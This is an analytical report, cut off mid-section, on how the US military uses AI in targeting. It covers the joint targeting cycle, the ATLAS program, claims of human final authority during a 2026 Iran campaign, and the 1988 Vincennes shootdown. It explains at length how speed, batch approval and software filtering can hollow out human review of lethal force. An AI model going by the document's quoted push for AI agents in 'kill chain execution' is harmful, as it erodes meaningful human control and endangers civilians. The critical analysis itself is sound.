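# Lethality, Human-Machine Teaming and Human Final Authority over Force in the US Military

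## How a US strike is decided and where software enters

The United States military uses artificial intelligence to find possible targets, sort the intelligence about them and help plan attacks. Its leaders say this makes their forces more lethal. In US military usage, lethality is the capacity of a force to destroy enemy people and equipment, though officers also use the word loosely for speed, reach, volume and accuracy of fire. Military leaders call the arrangement human-machine teaming, in which people and software or robots divide a military task so that the pair does better than either alone. They promise that a human will keep final authority, the power to approve or refuse a particular use of force. According to Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, commanders have repeatedly given this assurance, but the extent of AI's role in the "kill chain",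 the sequence from identifying a target to striking it, remains unsettled.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval alone may not secure control over decisions that AI has helped to shape. Much of the disagreement over whether approval is enough concerns who examines a target, at what stage, and with what information.

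The Joint Chiefs of Staff's public *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lays out a six-phase "joint targeting cycle" that all the US armed services share. The Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 but has not published it. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, says that a human operator starts each action under the existing rules, whereas the new text envisages AI starting some steps under a human supervisor. The 2018 edition is therefore a better guide to the stages of the process than to how much software now does in each.

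### One target through the cycle

Targeting means selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to each. A target is a specific thing that performs a function for the enemy. The Federation of American Scientists, quoting a military manual, gives the example of a front company that ships lethal aid to a terrorist network. The company is a target, but the network is an adversary and so not itself a target. The invented example used below is a fuel depot that supplies an enemy missile brigade and has a clinic across the road.

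Phase 1 begins before anyone has picked out the depot. The joint force commander, the officer in charge of the combined US forces in an operation, sets the objectives and issues guidance on which kinds of target come first, what counts as adequate identification, what forces may do to a target, and who may validate targets or approve the target list on the commander's behalf. Software has a small part in this phase, when staff use it to search databases for known sites that fit the objectives and to link those sites to the objectives.

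In phase 2, analysts develop the target. They study the enemy's fuel supply as a system, work out which parts matter and how fast the enemy could replace them, and choose the depot. They open an electronic target folder to hold the intelligence, imagery, planning notes and legal material on the site, and a certified analyst measures the exact points where weapons should land.

Recent software does the most at this stage. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes deep-learning models that recognise tanks, aircraft or soldiers in live sensor feeds, platforms that merge satellite, radar and social-media data into a single intelligence product, and language models that their makers advertise for drafting briefings and reports. Central Command, the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, has used this kind of object recognition "to identify where there might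 be threats", according to its chief technology officer, quoted in Airwars's *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). The Maven Smart System, the military's main AI-enabled targeting software, combines several of these functions. Every US regional command uses it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). One reason to use such software is the amount of information the military collects. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information "on the floor" because it had too few analysts to process it.

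Two checks come next, vetting and validation. In vetting, which is optional, intelligence agencies re-examine what the site is and does. The commander asks for it when a target is at high risk of being mischaracterised or may serve civilians as well as the enemy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting every target because that would strain the agencies and take attention away from the riskiest ones. This is a reasonable way to ration analysts, but it means somebody has to suspect a problem before the agencies take a second look, so a site that everyone takes for an ordinary military depot may never get one. The commander also doesn't have to follow the agencies' conclusion.

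A board or similar body must validate the depot as a target. It confirms that the depot fits the commander's guidance and that attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that govern when US forces may fight. The depot then goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if there are conditions on attacking it, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

The clinic should be on the separate no-strike list, which names hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other places that the law or the rules of engagement protect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015) gives a procedure for nominating and verifying entries and changing their status. The list protects the clinic only if someone has identified it and entered it. One national database holds the target lists, the no-strike lists and the text of the target folders. It copies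 itself continuously across hundreds of nodes, so corrections and mistakes both reach everyone quickly.

Legal review spans the cycle. A military lawyer, the staff judge advocate, must be immediately available, and commanders at every level should consult one during planning and execution. The lawyer advises on distinction, which requires that attacks be directed at military objectives and never at civilians as such, and on proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage. Both judgments rest on facts supplied by others. If an analyst has recorded the clinic as a warehouse, the lawyer's advice may be wrong even if the legal reasoning is correct.

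In phase 3, the military decides how to attack. Specialists called weaponeers enter the depot's size, shape and hardness and the weapon's altitude, range and angle of fall into a model, which calculates how many weapons are needed for a given level of damage. The military automated this calculation well before the current generation of AI. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Maven, a newer system, can also suggest possible targets and help staff rank ways of hitting them, down to the munitions and fuel required.

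Trained and certified staff also produce a collateral-damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to civilians and civilian property. If the estimate exceeds the limit for the theatre, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs of Staff insist that no formula or casualty figure alone should settle whether to strike. Defense Daily reports a dispute over the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which limits the expected civilian deaths a field commander may approve. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that without such a figure, or something like it, commanders lack a "forcing mechanism" for discussing what harm is acceptable. The Pentagon responds that its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates its method. Neither a cut-off value nor a rigorous method helps the invented clinic much if nobody knows it is there, because staff can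 count only the people they expect to find.

By phase 4, the commander's decision, the depot is one entry on a draft list ranked by priority, which may hold more targets than the available forces can hit. Staff have condensed the folder into a short brief. They present the plan, usually in summary, and the commander approves, rejects or changes the list. So in a planned campaign the commander normally exercises final authority over a list and a summary of the reasoning behind it. Everything that reaches the commander can be called the targeting picture. It includes the location, label, imagery, ranking, expected harm and options, and other people or their software have prepared each piece.

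The ranking of targets may change next. A defence official said in March 2026 that staff might give a generative AI system a list of possible targets and ask it which to strike first, with humans vetting the answer, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026).

In phase 5, the attacking units plan their missions, check that the depot still matters and that its location is accurate, and identify it before they fire. Former officials told Albergotti that reviewers check pre-selected targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly send the target for computer-vision analysis, which can compare satellite images for changes. On this account, software that is good at spotting small changes runs only after a person has spotted something. If it becomes apparent at any point that the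 depot is no longer a lawful military objective, US forces must cancel or suspend the attack.

In phase 6, assessment, analysts judge the damage to the depot, how well the weapons worked and what else they hit, and recommend whether to attack again. Their reports update the databases for the next round. An accurate hit on a wrongly labelled building can look like a success at first, because the earliest assessment mainly confirms that the weapon struck its target and estimates the damage.

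### Planned targets and targets of opportunity

The depot is a deliberate target because planners knew of it early enough to put it in a plan. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that forces find, or decide to attack, too late to include in a plan, usually within the current 24 hours of operations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones, since planners can often schedule an attack on something that moves. Some cases combine the two kinds of targeting. For an "on-call" target, such as a missile launcher that the enemy is likely to bring out of hiding, staff prepare the attack in advance and wait for the launcher to appear.

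Dynamic targeting shortens the process to six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A sensor detects something, other sensors confirm what and where it is, and operators keep it in view while staff validate it, check the restrictions, estimate collateral damage and pick a weapon. Someone with the authority then approves the attack. The general standards are the same as for a deliberate target, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that the target's file may contain less information. When one aircraft carries both the sensor and the weapon, its crew may complete the steps through the strike and a first assessment of it with much less outside coordination. The joint force commander must personally validate a small class of "time-sensitive" targets, and may accept more risk to civilians to strike them quickly, for instance to destroy weapons of mass destruction during a major war.

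A dynamic strike can draw on fresh information, often with the target in view, but leaves few minutes to question it. A deliberate strike allows time for several reviews, but the information may be out of date by then; Albergotti describes a Central Command target list that the United States has compiled over decades. He also reports that the military's AI is for now mostly designed to help with unknown or moving targets. Most of the machine assistance is therefore used where people have the least time to check it. Less is used on old target files, where a careful comparison of images might help most.

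### Software that advises and weapons that select

No weapon in the depot account selected its own target. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites an early example of an autonomous weapon, the Israeli Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could detect and attack enemy radars and arguably met the definition.

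Academic writers more often use the terms "in the loop" and "on the loop". A weapon with a human in the loop cannot attack until a person has chosen or approved the target, which roughly matches the semi-autonomous category. A weapon with a human on the loop can attack by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The same machine may fit either description. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage.

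A decision-support system, by contrast, gathers, sorts or recommends information for a human decision and does not itself release a weapon. Wood and colleagues recount that militaries have used such systems since the 1970s, at first with hand-built decision trees and now increasingly with models that learn from data. All the software in the depot's story is of this kind, and the Pentagon says the software it uses today is too. Amoussou reports that a defence official told Bloomberg the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

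In Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned attacks in the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguishes AI "supporting the kill chain" from AI "controlling" it. The distinction is clear at the extremes but blurs once software has narrowed the choice. Suppose a program ranks three depots for attack and leaves out the option of waiting a day for better imagery. The commander chooses freely among the three and is in the loop by any definition, but the program has already made part of the decision. Wood and colleagues list such framing effects among the risks of decision support. Definitions based on the weapon do not capture this well, and Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action to commanders would fit in the Pentagon's categories.

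### Trusting the machine too much or too little

People can rely on a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, as when a driver follows the satnav past a sign saying that the bridge is out. Algorithm aversion is rejecting a machine's output even when it is right or more reliable than one's own judgment. An example is someone who deletes a weather app after one bad forecast and guesses from the morning sky instead, even though the app was right more often.

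In targeting, an officer who trusts the software too much could approve a strike on a mislabelled building, while one who trusts it too little could dismiss a correct alert that a new wall and gate have appeared beside it. General warnings to trust the software less, or more, push people from one error towards the other. A way to tell whether a particular output is good would help, but that generally takes some knowledge from outside the software. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recognised part of this problem in 2018, when they cautioned targeting staff against relying on automation for expertise. They noted that a system that pulls in weather data automatically can deliver it to users who do not understand its weaknesses. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, gave Albergotti a similar warning about "short-circuiting critical human review".

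A fast pace makes such review harder. During the 2026 operations against Iran, US forces used AI to help strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, according to a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic. That averages one target about every three minutes. Reviewers may have had more than three minutes for each, because many people work in parallel and staff can prepare deliberate targets long before a war. At that pace, the number of reviewers and the hours each had matter as much as whether there was a final approval.

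The commander in the hypothetical case can remove the depot from the target list at any time, and nothing in US doctrine takes that power away. But to know that the depot should be removed, the commander needs to learn that the building across the road is a clinic, and needs time to investigate and a source of information other than the system that listed the depot.

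## How US military leaders connect human-machine teaming with lethality

In February 2019 the US Army asked companies and universities for help with the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), an AI system that would find targets for tank crews and aim at them. The Army wanted armoured vehicles to "acquire, identify, and engage" targets at least three times faster than crews could by hand. The news site Quartz covered the request under a headline about "AI-powered killing machines". The Army was rewording its notice and drafting talking points within days, according to Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019).

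In its new wording, the Army stated that ATLAS remained subject to Directive 3000.09 and that the notice did not change Pentagon policy, as Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* reported. The added paragraph did not mention a human decision to fire. Officials promised in interviews that a human would make that decision. Bob Stephan, the project officer, told Breaking Defense in *ATLAS* (2019) that the gun could not fire unless a soldier pressed a palm switch. Ryan McCarthy, then the Army's undersecretary, said its policy was to keep a human in the loop because people understand context. But a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense in *Fear & Loathing In AI* (2019) that the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive, and advised against implying that the department had set such a requirement. The officials' assurances covered the Army's design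 of one gun and its plans for using it, and did not establish a general rule.

The engineers said ATLAS would search infrared video, list "objects of interest" and point the gun at whichever one a crew member chose. It might flag a person who seemed to be carrying a weapon, but the soldier would have to judge whether that person was hostile. The crew could add or delete items, watch the same sensor feeds, switch the software off, or look out of the hatch. A commander approving a list of targets at a headquarters cannot see them directly.

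Critics thought the checks would be weaker in practice. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, said crews should look for targets themselves instead of waiting for the machine to offer them. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, told Army Technology that a person who can only veto the weapon's choice does not have meaningful human control. That standard requires the human to have enough information, time and power to affect the outcome. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who is generally optimistic about the technology, expected bright red cross-hairs on the screen to encourage soldiers to shoot when they shouldn't. He thought yellow markings, along with training that stressed soldiers' liability for mistakes, would make them more careful.

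The Army kept "Lethality" in the name and later changed "Automated" to "Aided". When a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) tapped a picture on the system's touchscreen that October, the system turned an unmanned turret towards the target and selected the ammunition.

### Robots at first contact

The Army's human-machine integrated formations, units that combine soldiers with ground robots and drones, began from a different concern, protecting soldiers. Gen. James Rainey, head of Army Futures Command, told soldiers at Fort Liberty in the summer of 2023 that "we should never again trade blood for first contact," according to Army Times' *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (2023). First contact is when a unit discovers an ambush or a minefield, often by getting hurt, and Rainey wanted machines to encounter these dangers before soldiers did.

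In the U.S. Army's *Rainey*, an account of his remarks on future warfare, he also called the soldier the Army's best weapon system and said that machines can increase both lethality and survivability. Gen. Randy George, the Army's chief of staff, similarly described technology in March 2024 as a way to make formations more efficient and lethal, according to Olay (2024), in *Promising experiment signals future integration of advanced tech into Army units*. The U.S. Army's *Army advances human-machine integration tests to enhance, fight with combat units* lists suppression of the enemy among the jobs robots could take over. Suppression usually means shooting at people so that they can't shoot back, so a programme intended to spare soldiers can also lead to armed robots.

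According to The Washington Times (2025), Lt. Col. Jonathan Judy, a military deputy for the programme, said in March 2025 that machines should make first contact and that the Army wanted to keep the "cognitive burden" on soldiers low. The Army planned to field its first human-machine platoon in fiscal year 2027, according to Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*. The Army's main message about these units in *Human-Machine Integration* is that machines will not replace humans, which leaves open who decides when a robot fires.

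### Cooper on the Iran war

The United States began its air campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. On 11 March Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, released a video in which he said that US forces had hit more than 5,500 targets. He credited "a combination of lethality, precision and rapid innovation" and said that AI tools helped his staff sift data and decide faster than the enemy could react. He said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot. In his next sentence he said that AI could turn "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) noted that Cooper didn't name the tools or the processes.

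He repeated both points at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April. He said his teams used AI every day to get through large amounts of information and decide faster, and that "humans are always in the loop in this process", according to *US highlights AI use in Iran operations*, a wire report in The Morung Express. In his written *Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (2026), dated 19 May, Cooper reported more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days and praised "cheap and lethal drones", but did not mention AI.

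### Hegseth's strategy and Bradley's caution

Two months before the war, on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a six-page AI strategy memorandum for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. Hegseth told the forces to use AI "to compound the lethality of our military" and wrote that "speed wins". He told officials to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". They were to measure how quickly they deployed AI and remove "blockers", which he said included testing and certification requirements that slow fielding. One of his seven priority projects would develop AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to "kill chain execution".

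The memorandum contains nothing about a human approving the use of force. It did not repeal Directive 3000.09, and its classified annexes may cover the subject. But Hegseth also ordered officials to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the memorandum, which includes several ways to measure speed but none to measure the quality of human review.

Hegseth took the same priorities to Congress on 29 April, telling the House Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon would "shortly announce a sub-unified command for autonomous warfare". A sub-unified command is a joint organisation under one of the larger commands, and creating one usually signals that leaders expect the mission to last. DefenseScoop's *Hegseth* (2026) could not establish whether he meant the autonomous warfare command that Southern Command had announced a week earlier. A spokesperson said that command would field autonomous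 systems to "increase lethality", among other purposes. The budget request included $54.6 billion for the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before.

The next day, in the written *Statement by Peter B. Hegseth, Secretary of War* (2026) for the Senate committee, he promised to spend every dollar on "lethal Soldiers, Sailors, Airmen, Marines, and Guardians" and said he had moved billions away from "nonlethal priorities". His section on AI is about getting tools to troops quickly and doesn't discuss who decides to use force.

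Adm. Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, was more cautious at the SOF Week conference in Tampa on 19 May. He called for a "reality check" on AI and said very few battlefield systems were "actually using true AI at the edge", according to Breaking Defense's *‘Have to be very careful’* (2026). "Machines can't be held accountable," he said, adding that a human would always be in the loop of the "delivery of violence".

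News reports often presented this as a warning against letting AI make lethal decisions, and it partly was. However, Sentinel Colorado reported that Bradley could also see a future in which AI determines which targets to hit, as long as humans are confident that it will deliver violence only where they intend. White and Schogol (2026) report in *AI in special operations will always have 'a human in the loop'* that the moderator had asked him about using AI to find targets. Bradley answered by comparing it to a sling, whose user must trust that the stone will go where he aims it. Unlike a slinger, who can see what he is aiming at, an officer who receives a target from software also has to ask whether it is the right one, and confidence that the weapon will hit it does not answer that question. Bradley did say that the person who decides must be able to trust that the violence will respect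 distinction and proportionality, but he did not explain how that person would check a machine's choice of target.

### What "lethality" and "teaming" mean

Official doctrine has no single definition of lethality. In *On Lethality*, Hinck, Hinck and colleagues (2025) found none in the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, although "lethal" and "lethality" occur in it 16 times. They cite the 2010 edition, so later ones may differ. The Army's main operations manual defines lethality as "the capability and capacity to destroy". The Marine Corps scores individual marines on speed, precision, executive control, adaptability and risk exposure. The Navy uses "distributed lethality" to mean spreading small groups of armed ships over a wide area. Air Force and Space Force doctrine use the word without defining it.

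In the 1960s the military analyst Trevor Dupuy compared the lethality of weapons by estimating how many people each could kill in an hour. Software that finds targets has no score of its own on such a scale. Breaking Defense reported during the ATLAS dispute that the military now applies the word "lethality" to anything that makes a weapon more effective, such as a new infrared sensor on a tank. The Army could therefore call ATLAS a lethality system even if it had no control over the trigger.

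In *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, a chapter for a Pentagon institute in Hawaii, Watson (2026) argues that AI moves the source of lethality from the warhead to the system for deciding where to send it. The missile stays the same, but the force finds, ranks and attacks targets sooner. This is close to what Cooper described. Outsiders can verify a missile's range more easily than a change in decision-making.

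Human-machine teaming is also a loose term. In *Battlefield Applications for HMT* (2023), the Atlantic Council urged the Pentagon to widen its definitions to include software with no physical form, such as decision-support tools. The Air Force already uses the phrase for experiments with AI in battle management, according to Nellis Air Force Base's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (2026). The Army tends to say "human-machine integration" and to use it for robots. An article in a U.S. Army professional bulletin discusses what that phrase means and cites the Oxford English Dictionary to define "machine".

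### The evidence for greater lethality

Leaders use "lethality" to cover at least five claims, and the public evidence for them is uneven.

The most common claim is that teaming speeds up decisions. The threefold improvement in the ATLAS notice was a goal, but by late October 2020 the Army was saying that crews could engage three targets in the time normally needed for one, according to the description of an Army video in Thompson (2020), *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*. That description includes no test results, and Breaking Defense reported the same month that the 44 soldiers who had tried the system had not yet fired live ammunition. Automatic aiming plausibly saves time, since a tank gunner otherwise has to line up the sights, measure the range and set the ammunition type by hand, but how much time it would save in combat is less clear. As commander of the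 war, Cooper was in a position to know about the change from "hours" to "seconds" that he described, but he did not name the process, so outsiders cannot compare his claim with other evidence.

The evidence on whether AI increases the number of targets struck comes from Cooper, whose figure of 13,500 strikes in 38 days averages about 355 a day. The figures show that the campaign was large and fast, but they don't isolate the effect of AI, because the pace also depended on the number of aircraft, the stock of munitions and the targets planners had prepared before the war. Estimating AI's share would require a comparison with a similar campaign, or with similar staffs working without the tools.

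The evidence on longer reach mostly concerns technology other than AI. The 50mm rounds in the ATLAS trials fly twice as far as the 25mm rounds on the Army's Bradley vehicles, but the added range comes from the gun. Cooper reported the first US combat use of a class of one-way attack drones, at about a tenth of the usual cost of comparable missions, or less. The lower cost lets a force afford to do more at a distance, though Cooper did not attribute this gain to AI. AI may let a force track things from farther away. Watson points to systems that follow ships across large parts of the Indo-Pacific in near real time.

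Accuracy can mean hitting the point aimed at or choosing the right target. Army scientists calculated that two well-placed airbursts can kill as many infantry as 96 non-explosive rounds. That calculation measures the effect of shells and fuses, not whether the people fired on are enemy infantry. The public case for better identification was mostly a prediction in 2019. Bruce Jette, then the Army's acquisition chief, said in Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) that soldiers under extreme stress "may make more mistakes than robots" if he set the system up properly. He may have been right, but he gave no error rates for soldiers or robots.

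The claim that human-machine teaming exposes fewer soldiers to danger is the most straightforward. If a robot enters a minefield first, a soldier doesn't have to. This principle is now Army doctrine. Under the operations manual, as updated in March 2025, units are to make contact with sensors, unmanned systems or the smallest element possible, according to the U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’*. Much of this benefit does not require AI that chooses targets, since a remotely driven robot can also go first. There will be no casualty data from the new formations until the Army has fielded them and used them in combat.

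### Whether teaming protects civilians

The strongest argument for human-machine teaming is that it could make a force more dangerous to its enemies and safer for everyone else. People do some military tasks badly. A frightened gunner has seconds to act and a poor view, and an analyst has more footage than anyone could watch. Software doesn't get tired, and it may detect something that would lead a person to hold fire. Robots at the front might also let soldiers wait for a better look, since the soldiers wouldn't be under fire themselves, and a commander may be willing to lose a machine to find out who is in a building. Time that software saves on sorting could also go into checking.

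The civilian-protection argument depends on what the military builds the software to look for. Engineers described ATLAS as searching for potential targets. Scharre compared it to the blind-spot monitor on a car and expected it to make crews less likely to miss an intended target. A tool like that helps crews find enemies, but they still have to look for civilians themselves. The argument is much stronger for software that also flags a playground, a changed entrance or an old date on an image, if somebody has time to act on the flag.

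Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch objects to the priority itself, telling Wilkins (2026) in *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* that "a sole focus on achieving maximum lethality is inherently incompatible with civilian protection". The word "sole" matters because a capacity to destroy does not by itself conflict with the law of war, and a force that can hit exactly what it intends may do less harm than a less precise one. But if leaders judge spending and staff mainly by lethality, a lawyer's review or a civilian-harm analyst will look like a burden, because the benefit usually comes from preventing a strike.

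Some of the record supports her. The University of Arizona's *War Department Refocuses on AI, Hypersonics and Directed Energy* reports that Hegseth has used the phrase "maximum lethality" about his technology priorities, and Wilkins quotes him deriding "stupid rules of engagement". At a congressional hearing in May, Cooper confirmed that cuts across the department under Hegseth had reduced Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, according to the Miami Herald (2026). Lawmakers also questioned him about a missile strike on an Iranian school, which preliminary findings attributed to outdated intelligence. According to another Miami Herald report, Cooper defended his staff as proactive and said they had warned Iranians more than 100 times about the danger of being used as human shields. Such warnings may save lives, but they don't replace staff who look for civilians that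 the target file has missed.

### When the speed claim and the final-decision claim can both hold

In public remarks, commanders usually say both that AI makes their forces faster or more efficient and that humans keep the final decision. The Army mentioned a palm switch along with a threefold gain in speed. Cooper said in consecutive sentences that humans make the decisions and that AI saves hours, and in April he again mentioned faster decisions and humans in the loop. Bradley said that AI was making his forces more efficient before he gave his assurance of human control. In his January memorandum, which gives instructions to subordinates, Hegseth included the speed claim but not the assurance.

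The claims are compatible if software saves time on work other than judgment. In an invented example, a tank crew needs 30 seconds per target: 20 to find it, aim and choose ammunition, and 10 to decide whether to shoot. If software cut the 20 seconds to nothing, the crew would be three times faster and the gunner would still have the full 10 seconds to decide. Any further gain would shorten the decision, leaving the gunner six seconds at five times the original speed. If the decision took 15 of the original 30 seconds, automating everything else would only double the speed. The greatest gain in speed that leaves judgment alone is therefore the original total time divided by the time the human needs to decide.

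Even a threefold increase in speed changes the gunner's job. The gunner used to have 20 seconds of other work with each decision, but now makes one decision after another without a break. The Army also hoped AI would let one person do the work of both commander and gunner. This would remove a colleague who might notice a mistake. The Breaking Defense reporter who tried ATLAS doubted this was wise, since a modern crew may need someone whose whole job is to make sense of incoming information.

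Approving targets in batches is another way to go faster. Jette told Breaking Defense in 2019 that "time is the weapon" and that there would "always be a man" in or on the loop. In his on-the-loop example, the system proposes five targets in sequence, a person approves them once, and the gun engages all five. He also suggested that an officer might study drone imagery and clear a whole platoon of robots to fire on a group of targets. A human makes the final decision in both cases, but by the time the gun reaches the fifth approved target, someone may have surrendered or a car may have pulled up beside it. Russell replied that in such an arrangement the algorithm is making the decisions about recognition and firing. That is about right if the officer only glances at a list, but it goes too far if the officer examines each target carefully and can still stop the gun.

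Faster sorting at a headquarters tends to produce more potential targets. The commander can then add reviewers, let targets wait, or give each one less attention. Cooper's two claims are easy to reconcile in the first two cases. In the third, a human still makes every final decision but has less time to find a reason to reject a target.

Watson argues that formal authority can remain intact while algorithms determine which information is visible. Cooper said his tools help leaders "cut through the noise". Even with more time, an officer who sees only what such a filter lets through can't easily check what it has removed, which might include a report that a building has changed hands. To catch that omission, someone needs access to the unfiltered material and a reason to look at it. Cooper has not said publicly how long reviewers spent on each target, how many targets they rejected or what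 they could see besides the software's output.

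## The Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

Much more is public about two older disasters than about how US forces reviewed targets in Iran. In 1988 a Navy crew using the Aegis system shot down an Iranian airliner, and in 2003 Army crews using the Patriot system shot down two friendly aircraft. In every case people had the power to prevent or stop the shot. Both systems followed rules that programmers had written and did not learn from data.

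### Seven minutes on the Vincennes

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. The ship carried Aegis, a system that combines radar tracking, displays and missile control. The captain, Will Rogers III, had reasons to expect an air attack. An Iraqi jet had hit USS Stark the year before, Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian flights also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an assault around the 4 July holiday.

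Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, left that airfield at 10:17, 27 minutes late. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Adm. William Fogarty, reconstructs the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. Aegis detected the aircraft 47 nautical miles away. An operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". The identification supervisor checked the airline schedule, but it was of little help because the flight was late.

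Aircraft carry transponders that answer a ship's query with a code. Normally only military aircraft send Mode II codes, while both civilian and military aircraft can send Mode III. Flight 655 sent the same Mode III code throughout. At about 10:20, however, the supervisor saw a Mode II code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. Another crew member then tagged the airliner "F-14" on the large screen in front of the senior officers. The Mode II code appeared only once, and Fogarty concluded that it could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it took off, but his query equipment did not follow it. The equipment kept checking for replies near the airfield until someone moved the setting by hand, and the weather that day carried signals unusually far.

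The ship broadcast warnings on the military and international distress frequencies and got no answer. Fogarty thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb to monitor the distress channel, and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft they were for. At 10:21 the Vincennes told the regional task force commander that it would shoot at 20 miles unless the F-14 turned away. The commander, who had no live data link to check the identification, agreed but told the ship to warn the aircraft first. Around this time an officer jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

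Rogers did not fire at 20 miles, because the ship had detected no radar emissions that would confirm a fighter. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns had jammed, so the ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other to bear, and books and loose equipment fell from the desks. When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, the petty officer who relayed tactical information began reporting that it was descending, although it was climbing. He repeated the report whenever the circuit was free, and by the end he was yelling. About 20 to 30 seconds after the first report, Rogers decided to fire. The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet, inside its assigned airway, and all 290 people aboard died.

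### Why Rogers fired

Rogers had known about the aircraft for less than four minutes and had spent most of that time dealing with the gunboats. He testified that it was heading straight for his ship, ignoring warnings, and flying lower and farther from the centre of the airway than the airliners he was used to seeing. His officers had also told him that it was transmitting an F-14's code, accelerating and descending.

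Rogers could have checked the last of these points. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, but consoles had a small read-out that gave a selected aircraft's altitude as a number. Rogers left the read-outs to operators he considered better trained to use them. He relied on his senior air-defence officer, who had a read-out directly in front of him but didn't look at it before passing on the report. "I had no reason to doubt them," the officer said of the sailors who had called out the descent.

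Investigators never fully explained the false reports. Navy medical officers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit their expectations. Fogarty also thought that the petty officer might have read out the shrinking distance to the aircraft and that others mistook it for altitude. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software's part in military accidents, reports a third explanation, from Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway. The Vincennes had first reported the airliner to other ships as track 4474, but the system changed it to 4131, the number that the frigate USS Sides had given it. Anyone who then asked for data on 4474 would have received data on a distant US Navy aircraft that was coming in to land. Fogarty ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but that does not settle what happened to 4474. His own timeline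 shows that an operator selected track 4474 at 10:22 and found an aircraft 110 miles away.

The crew of the Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, reached a different conclusion. Two sailors read the civilian-type code and took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight. They recalled telling the officer in charge of the ship's weapons, who did not remember being told. The captain judged the aircraft no threat, partly because its course would take it clear of his ship and partly because of what he knew about the F-14's ability to attack ships. Unlike the Vincennes, the Sides was not in a gun battle. Still, people with similar information could doubt the F-14 label in the time available.

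### Whether Aegis identified an airliner

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to show the harm algorithm aversion can do. They cite *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. That study relies on a 2018 article in a naval magazine.

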